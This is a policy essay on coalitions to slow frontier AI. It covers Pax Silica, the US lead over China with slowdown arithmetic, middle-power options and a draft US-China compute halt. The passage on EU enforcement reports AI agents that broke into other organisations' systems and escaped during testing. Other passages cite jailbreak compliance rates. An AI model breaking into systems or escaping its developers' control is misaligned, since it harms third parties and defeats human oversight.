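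Pax Silica grew quickly. After a second summit in June 2026, it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Thirty-five countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Critics cited by Bean complain that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

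On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, they agree that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task. The technology includes the parts, software and knowledge behind AI, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. They also stress cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own export rules.

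The declaration is a political statement and doesn't commit the signatories to any particular control. Its most concrete promise is to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI security and resilience. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), participants at the signing meeting discussed what these groups might produce in six months. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises questions about how Washington will finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama.

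More signatures may follow. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later, citing comments to the Financial Times by Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times still reported ten signatories.

| | Amodei's coalition | The San Francisco Declaration |
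|---|---|---|
| Members | Democracies first | Mostly democracies, with two Gulf monarchies |
| Chips | Free sharing inside, denial to adversaries | Each country keeps its own rules and helps to enforce the others' |
| AI safety | Compatible testing rules | No common tests |
| Defence | Mutual defence with AI and against it | Joint protection of technology and infrastructure |
| Repression | Members must reject it | No comparable condition |
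| Growth | Countries join by meeting standards | Countries join by signing |

Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies without competitive national elections, and one party has governed Singapore since before independence. All three have money, data centres or ports that an AI supply chain can use. The two members with the tightest chokepoints, Taiwan and the Netherlands, were not among the ten. Their absence doesn't weaken the existing controls, because Dutch export restrictions apply anyway and TSMC still needs American equipment. This suggests that the declaration adds little to the power to withhold chips, which rests on national laws.

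The United States also doesn't treat all the signatories as trusted partners, whereas members of Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips freely. Within a day or so of the signing, the United States announced the data-centre rule, which requires a licence for many shipments of advanced chips to Singapore and the Emirates.

The most important difference between the two coalitions is their purpose. Pax Silica is meant to keep AI supplies flowing to its members and out of hostile hands. Its members could fully achieve that while their companies trained models as fast and carelessly as they liked. Pax Silica might still be useful to a future safety coalition, because its members are getting used to discussing chips and smuggling together, but they would have to agree on an entirely new purpose.

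The declaration doesn't mention China, but it refers to "hostile actors" who might gain a military or intelligence advantage from stolen technology (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country. Beijing was unconvinced, and on 16 November the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and said "there should be no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". She did not threaten retaliation, and she confirmed that Beijing and Washington were still in touch about Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, due later that week.

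## How much time a lead over China buys

A coalition that leaves China out can slow its own developers only until China catches up. How long that takes depends on the size of the coalition's lead and how fast each side moves. The arithmetic below is a simplified illustration, because real progress comes in jumps and no single number captures it.

### The arithmetic of slowing down

Suppose the coalition leads by L months of progress at the normal frontier pace. It then slows to a fraction s of that pace, while the outsider moves at a fraction r. After t months the coalition has advanced by st and the outsider by rt, so the lead is L − (r − s)t. If s is below r, the outsider catches up after L/(r − s) months. At full speed the coalition would have advanced by t instead of st, so by then it has delayed the frontier by (1 − s)t, or L(1 − s)/(r − s) months.

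With a lead of six months and a coalition moving at half speed, the results are as follows.

| Outsider's pace (r) | Months until parity | Months gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.5 or less | Never | No limit: six more for every year of pacing |

When r is 1, s cancels out and the gain equals the lead, however much the coalition slows down. A complete stop would use up the six-month lead in six months. Slowing to 90 per cent of the normal pace would make it last five years, but either way the frontier would end up six months behind where it would otherwise have been.

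When r is below 1, the coalition gains more time from a gentle slowdown than from a drastic one. Against an outsider moving at 0.75, it gains 8 months by stopping completely, 12 months by moving at half speed, and 36 months by moving at 0.7, although that last gain takes ten years. If the coalition matches the outsider's pace, its lead never shrinks, and it can continue for as long as it can hold the outsider to that pace.

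Slowing the outsider can therefore gain more time than extending the lead. In the first row of the table, two extra months of lead would gain two months, while cutting r from 1 to 0.75 would gain six months. A cautious coalition would stop before parity, since it can't measure its lead exactly. If it kept two months in reserve, a six-month lead against an outsider at full speed would give it only four months.

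### What sets China's pace

The size of today's gap doesn't determine r. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a coalition considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if it slowed down. They divide China's AI capabilities into a home-grown part, which comes from Chinese computing power, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return home and the use of American models to speed up Chinese research.

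China has substantial home-grown AI talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, and more and more of them stay to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Money and chips are scarcer, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Published methods help every developer, but American companies now publish much less than they did. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) notes that OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. IFP would like companies to return to that practice, and thinks China would gain little because its leading developers probably already know most of the general findings.

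Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer skip some of the costly trial and error that went into building that model. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation. Moonshot, one of the developers Anthropic accuses, says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from architectural changes. Chip shortages limit distillation because they keep a developer's models small, and a small model learns less from a much larger one.

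Theft reduces L instead of raising r. A spy who copied the weights of the best American model would wipe out the lead in a day. IFP says that AI companies currently can't prevent this if a well-resourced state attempts it. The thief would still lack the chips and know-how to improve the model quickly, so a coalition moving at full speed might pull ahead again. A coalition that was already pacing would have to speed up or accept parity. Better security costs little compared with what is at stake. The research organisation RAND estimates that a small, highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million.

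Slowing the American frontier also slows China to the extent that China follows it. Let s be the coalition's pace and h the pace China could manage alone, both as fractions of full speed. If the rest of China's pace comes from following, its total pace is r = h + (1 − h)s, and a lead of L months gains L/h months, whatever s is. If h is 0.5, a coalition that drops to half speed slows China to 0.75, and a six-month lead gains 12 months. If h is 0.8, the same lead gains 7.5 months.

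Cutting China off from American models and chips would help further. If it removed all the benefit of following, r would fall to h, and with h at 0.5 the coalition could stay at half speed without losing its lead. But nobody has a good measurement of h, and the extra effort that exclusion provokes would probably raise it over time.

News from China in November suggests that r can fall. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would at least halve Moonshot's pace if each release brought the same improvement as before. Both accounts come from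 anonymous sources. Moonshot is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe.

Moonshot is also unusually exposed to US curbs on overseas computing. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, several of which combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Delaying Moonshot achieves little if DeepSeek keeps developing its models. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at a competitive level.

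The biggest risk to these calculations is that r could rise above 1. If AI systems soon do most AI research, an outsider that reaches that stage without limiting its pace might accelerate sharply. At r = 1.5, a coalition moving at half speed would lose a six-month lead in six months and gain only three months.

### How large the lead is

Evaluators usually measure the gap by looking back from a new Chinese model's release to the earliest date on which an American model scored as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. The best American model by then scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't measure how long Z.ai will need to reach that score.

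The measured lead also depends on the date of measurement, and averages taken only on release days understate it. A developer that releases a model four months behind the frontier and then nothing for half a year will be ten months behind by the end, unless the frontier has slowed.

Using its own index, which combines the results of many tests, Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The lag is longer in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. These figures compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with America. Anthropic says that Chinese developers are beginning to keep their best models private. If so, the figures would overstate how far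 China is behind.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, examines hacking in more detail. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks and one nearly seven months old on the networks. In 2025 the institute had found gaps of six to ten months. The networks had no active defenders. The institute also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns that the results don't show how soon open models will match the large jump in ability that American models made in April.

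The US government estimated a longer lag for one Chinese model and similar lags for another. CAISI, the testing agency since renamed CAISSI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. CAISI's evaluations include unpublished tests, which developers can't prepare for. On one of these, GLM-5.2 did much worse at software engineering than an American model that Z.ai claims GLM-5.2 surpassed on standard coding tests.

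The British and American agencies then tested Kimi K3 together. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated 20-hour attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It failed to achieve the most serious kind of exploit in all 41 attempts, while the best American models averaged 20 successes. The agencies ran only a few tests and didn't convert the results into a lead in months.

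Some people think the gap between American and Chinese AI has nearly gone. Stanford's AI Index called it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued in July that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

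A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability, especially on easy tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview scored 57. The second result matters more to a government worried about dangerous capabilities.

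Most of these measurements put China between four and eight months behind. They cover only models that evaluators can access, which excludes both sides' secret projects. The trend is less clear. CAISI found a widening gap, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant one, and the British institute found that open models were catching up in hacking. A roughly constant gap means China has been advancing at about the frontier's pace, so r has been close to 1. If r stayed there during a slowdown, the coalition would gain four to eight months.

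### Two plans for a longer lead

*2028*, which Anthropic published in May, describes two ways the next two years could go. In the first, the US government stops chip smuggling, restricts China's use of foreign data centres and blocks distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. Democracies have time to set rules, and most of the world uses American AI.

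In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the remaining gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. It also sells cheap, adequate models and data centres to poorer countries, which gives it influence over them.

Like Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Anthropic argues that a close race would make AI less safe, and it adds that governments would hesitate to regulate. It cites evidence that Chinese developers are careless, including a test in which an older DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence that a Chinese lead could be dangerous, but little evidence that American companies would become more careful if they were further ahead. Chinese safeguards have also improved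 somewhat. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious hacking requests even when testers used a public jailbreak, although it never refused to help build an attack step by step.

A 12-to-24-month lead would allow a much longer slowdown, but *2028* doesn't propose one. Four months later, in his first essay on pacing, Amodei connected the lead to a slowdown.

In a report responding to the employees' letter of July, IFP estimates the current lead at about eight months. The United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but sales, smuggling and cloud rental reduce the advantage in available computing power to about tenfold. Tighter controls could raise that to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months, according to an estimate from the American AI industry. In the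 best case, the lead could exceed two years, but chip controls or other measures would have to supply at least nine months of that.

The think tank wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous, though it doesn't want a slowdown now. Developers who crossed one of those thresholds would have reason to move researchers and computing power to safety research, defences against attack and useful applications. A longer lead would make this shift easier to justify, because the United States could make it without falling behind. The think tank also wants the government to fund ways to check how other countries use their chips, so that it could later make agreements with them.

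Even a two-year lead would be temporary. IFP thinks the computing power needed to reach a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year, counting improvements in data, later training and basic algorithms. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's frontier in about a year, and one with a hundredth in about two, if it kept up with new methods. IFP expects Chinese organisations to have widely usable models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, about eight months after Mythos was first released.

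### Whether the lead would go to safety

In the formula, a coalition that doesn't slow down has s equal to 1 and gains nothing, however long its lead. The plans therefore depend on somebody deciding to use the lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a longer lead was always better.

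Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. American officials have often described China as catching up even when evaluations consistently showed its models were behind, because they also worry about its energy supply, its factories or some secret advantage. A longer lead on benchmarks wouldn't calm those fears. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, expressed the same attitude when he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Someone who believes that will also want to keep every month of a longer lead.

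Some ways of extending the lead, such as letting AI systems speed up American AI research, would also create the danger that the extra time is supposed to address. But blocking distillation and protecting weights hold China back without making American models more dangerous.

A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition within the United States. OpenAI will still worry about Anthropic if both are two years ahead of Moonshot, so a binding American law would be necessary however large the lead. Congress could reduce the temptation to keep waiting by setting in advance the lead at which pacing must begin. That would require an agreed way to measure the lead, and current estimates for a single model can differ by several months.

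The other main objection is that efforts to extend the lead may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Anthropic and IFP expect the opposite, because a country that is far behind has less bargaining power. A large lead might persuade Beijing that it can't win a race, but it might also convince Beijing that a joint slowdown would lock in American superiority, which would be a good reason to refuse one.

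The measures could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. China would probably ask for access to chips in return for restraint, and a coalition that had built its strategy on a long lead would find that hard to grant. Every chip it conceded would raise r and leave the coalition less time to respond if China later broke the agreement.

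## A coalition without the United States

None of the coalitions examined so far could slow American developers without the US government's agreement. Middle powers could try to get around this by building frontier systems themselves, setting conditions for selling AI in their markets, or withholding supplies that American developers need.

Other states have had more reason to try to form a coalition without the United States since June 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, writes that the American government was worried about cybersecurity at home and didn't seriously consider the effect on its allies.

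### Building their own frontier systems

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, argues that "bridge powers" could train frontier models together by pooling computing power, researchers and data. Bridge powers are countries with substantial AI resources but too little scale to stay at the frontier alone. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many countries use the model, so they can share that cost and then each run their own copy.

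Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in the G7 countries other than the United States, 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The counts come from a database of large clusters, so they are far below the world total of 17.1 million, but they suggest that the six countries have about 7 per cent as much compute as the United States. If the six governments linked all 79,000 chips together and used them for nothing else, they could complete the illustrative training run described earlier in just over six weeks. But a frontier developer also needs chips for the many experiments that come before the main run.

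The supply of chips will grow slowly. The blueprint projected that the European Union would have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. The European Commission did not open its tender until July 2026, and Brookings reports that the first sites will probably not operate until about mid-2028.

The cost of competing is rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A developer may need several of each in a year. They value the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion and think existing and planned capacity could produce frontier models in the next few years. Keeping up after that, they think, would probably take significantly more investment. Brookings is more pessimistic, estimating that even a narrower effort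 focused on robots and industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. By comparison, five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

According to the blueprint, 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China. The list comes from Google Scholar's "machine learning" category, and a researcher counts if they work in such a country or come from one. A Canadian who has spent 20 years at Google in California would count. Some researchers working abroad might go home for a good salary and a project they believed in, but the figure doesn't show how many would. Citations are also an imperfect guide to who can get a huge training run to work.

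Even with enough money and researchers, the project would need American permission. According to a footnote in the blueprint, sufficient computing power means, in practice, American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, also depends on American chips and plans to use about 27,500 from Nvidia. The US government could probably stop either project from becoming a serious rival by cutting off its chips.

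If the project succeeded anyway, the world would have another frontier developer, and the existing ones would still be free to race. In the earlier example, three careless builders had a 27.1 per cent chance of at least one loss of control. Adding a fourth, careful builder with a 1 per cent risk raises that chance to 27.8 per cent. If the newcomer persuaded one of the others to be equally careful, through example or bargaining power, the chance would fall to 20.6 per cent. Abecassis and colleagues hope for something like this because they expect a responsible project to attract researchers and give its members more say in international rules. A third source of frontier AI would also make it harder for the United States or China to dominate everyone else. But Forethought, a research organisation, recommends against trying because catching up with the United States looks so difficult. It would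 rather see middle powers secure access to American systems and build factories, robots and chips that powerful AI will need.

### Conditions for selling in Europe

The EU already regulates foreign developers through its AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based and requires foreign developers to appoint a representative there. Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is enough to incur a fine, according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by The Next Web. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties and must deal with risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

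The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for inadequate safeguards (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The maximum fine for OpenAI would have been just under €400 million on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The Commission can also ban a model from the European market, but it is not currently considering this.

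Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

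On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems, how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and said that investigations were possible (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Earlier in the year, only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

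The Act may not cover the escapes, because they happened while the companies were testing the agents. Some lawyers say the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but says the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the courts accept this interpretation, the EU would gain authority only after a model had escaped.

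Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. A developer could follow that advice and still use the system in an American data centre to help build a more dangerous successor.

Leicht points out in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that rules on sales can still change how companies develop AI, because making a separate product for Europe is impractical. The size of this effect depends on the cost of complying. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, including $10 billion in the EU. It would accept tests costing $1 billion to keep its European customers, but not a limit on internal research that let a competitor overtake it and cost it $15 billion in worldwide sales. Faced with such a limit, it could leave Europe or delay releasing its best models there. European rules are therefore better suited to requiring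 common tests than to limiting the pace of development.

Leicht doubts that the EU will enforce even its current rules once they become a burden, because American companies can ask their government for help. Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July. An EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement, according to ZDFheute. The EU's cybersecurity agency also waited months for access to the leading models because of a temporary American export ban.

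### Withholding supplies

An embargo on chips and chipmaking supplies could slow American developers even if the US government objected. The coalition could withhold chips (Taiwan), memory (South Korea), lithography machines (the Netherlands), and photoresists and other supplies (Japan). Taiwan's embargo would work fastest because new chips go into use in data centres almost immediately, whereas existing factories could keep working for a while without new Dutch machines.

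Under a complete embargo, American developers would still have their existing chips and could keep improving their algorithms. On the earlier estimates, new chips multiply the world's AI compute by 3.3 a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of 2.8, for combined growth of about 9.3-fold. Without new chips, growth would fall to 2.8-fold, a little under half the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that researchers could keep finding better algorithms without more chips for experiments, so the real slowdown might be larger. An embargo could therefore slow AI development substantially, at least for a few years, but not halt it.

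The suppliers would probably be unwilling to embargo the United States. It has treaties to defend Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and it is Taiwan's main source of weapons. Taiwan could make the most powerful threat but would take the greatest risk, since it would harm the country most likely to help it against a Chinese attack. An embargo would also help China catch up, because China already has to manage without the best foreign machines. The Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments probably wouldn't want that, however worried they were about American AI.

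Brookings expects some American retaliation even against a friendly project to give middle powers more independence. Washington could attach conditions to chip sales, tighten cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or pressure countries that rely on it for security. An embargo would surely provoke a stronger response. Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks countries in the chip supply chain might try it if AI had already made their situation desperate.

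Threats to cut off supplies also lose force when countries carry them out. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). The United States has far more money to respond the same way, although it would take much longer to replace Dutch or Taiwanese technology. The episode is also a bad sign for cooperation between Japan and South Korea, which would both have to take part in a serious embargo.

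Brookings therefore advises middle powers not to threaten to withhold their supplies. It recommends "modular sovereignty", or keeping independent capacity in the most important parts of the AI industry while relying on foreign suppliers for the rest. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the cost of large training runs and computing facilities, and each would control how it used the results. They would concentrate on buyers that care who operates the system, such as hospitals and the operators of power grids and railways. Governments would support the new suppliers by promising to buy from them. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, while at most €10 billion of public money is on offer for gigafactories.

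This plan is more realistic than matching American spending, but it isn't meant to govern frontier AI. Even if a German hospital ran on a European system, OpenAI could still train any model it wanted in Texas. The plan's main value for governance is that European governments might enforce their own laws more firmly if an American cut-off would do less damage.

### Deterring a race or brokering an agreement

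Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to go much further and prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They propose a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which AI research was too dangerous and on penalties for it, which would escalate from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence. They would act together so that a superpower couldn't retaliate against them one at a time.

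The plan can start without the United States or China. As the coalition grew, each would have more reason to join before the other, because the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. If this worked, middle powers would bring about an agreement between the two countries that neither would have started.

The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries. Members would also have strong incentives to leave. The United States could offer a member chips, military protection or a trade deal to leave, and the others would then face greater retaliation with less support. Leicht makes a similar objection and adds that the plan gives its members no way to back down. The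 proposers accept that economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach.

Washington may also try to stop a separate coalition from forming. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter saying that signing up to Pax Silica was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The immediate target was China's new AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China.

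Middle powers could instead help the United States and China trust each other's promises. Nicolas Miailhe, who helped write the Oxford blueprint, argues in the Korea Times article *AI race needs a brake pedal* that pooling resources would give middle powers the expertise and standing to take part in verification. Several of them already cooperate through a network of AI safety institutes. A Chinese developer might admit a Singaporean inspector more readily than an American one. Countries that host American troops or enforce American export controls, including many of those with the most technical expertise, would find it harder to look neutral. Any inspectors would also need invitations from both the United States and China.

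None of this lets middle powers achieve any of the five goals against the wishes of the United States or China. They can do some useful things without permission, such as improving their defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which Leicht thinks should be a priority. Some middle powers are also necessary to larger plans, such as keeping advanced chips from China or dangerous open-weight models from terrorists.

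Their help with export controls may give them more usable leverage than an embargo would. The Dutch government could, for example, ask for binding American safety rules in return for agreeing to the next round of restrictions on China. Washington might still retaliate, or extend its own law to the Dutch machines, but the Netherlands would be refusing a new request and could leave its existing controls in place.

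## The United States and China together

Middle powers can't govern frontier AI if the United States or China objects, but those two countries might be able to govern it together. Supporters of this coalition think that no group could succeed without both countries, and that the two together have enough power to deal with everyone else.

A halt lasting years would require both countries, because only the United States can stop American developers and China already has enough chips to train large models. The United States could slow down for a few months without China's agreement by giving up its lead.

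The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States halted development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It estimates that if both countries halted without restraining others, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement between the two countries might therefore be enough for a slowdown of a year or two, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last.

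Even a couple of years may be optimistic. The rest of the world has about 18 per cent of all AI compute, which on the earlier estimates equals 3.1 million H100 chips, more than China has. That compute is spread across many countries, and American companies own some of it. But a halt would leave thousands of American and Chinese researchers without their usual work, and a government in Europe or the Gulf could offer to hire them.

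The United States and China would almost be enough to establish shared safety tests, since their companies make nearly all of the most widely used models. They could do less to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, since open-weight models can come from any country.

### The proposed halt

Under the draft agreement, members would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would need none. The illustrative training run described earlier is 120 times the upper limit. Even the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about three times that limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but members would prohibit training them further beyond 10²³ operations. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

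Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation is used to train them. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can calculate in advance how much computation the training will use.

A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as the one from the illustrative run in a little over four years. At the tenfold annual rate that IFP thinks possible, this would take about two years.

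The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, could continue.

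In the United States, these restrictions would probably face a constitutional challenge. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech. It might have done so after the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an account of how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case.

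### Registering the chips

Members would have to keep every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had very fast connections or worked together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely.

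The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s working with eight-bit numbers at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster would therefore be too slow for most prohibited training. The threshold in the American data-centre rule of November is about 47 times as high because the rule's only purpose is to keep China from renting large amounts of compute.

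### Who would decide

An executive council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The council would set policy, choose the head of the technical body and approve surprise inspections. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could invite other countries to its discussions and later admit them as members.

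Its decisions would need consensus, so neither country could relax the halt without the other. The same rule could also let a government suspected of cheating block an inspection of itself, which a final treaty would have to prevent.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. The main incentive to join is that members could own, make and trade chips under supervision. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join under this pressure. This is more plausible for a US-China coalition than for an American or middle-power one, because a country that fell out with one superpower couldn't turn to the other for chips.

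Scher and colleagues concede that the plan has serious drawbacks. It would forgo useful AI systems, hurt the industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor computing and research. Scher and colleagues reply that a race is more dangerous for freedom, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, could hold power permanently.

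### Why Taiwan and the Netherlands still matter

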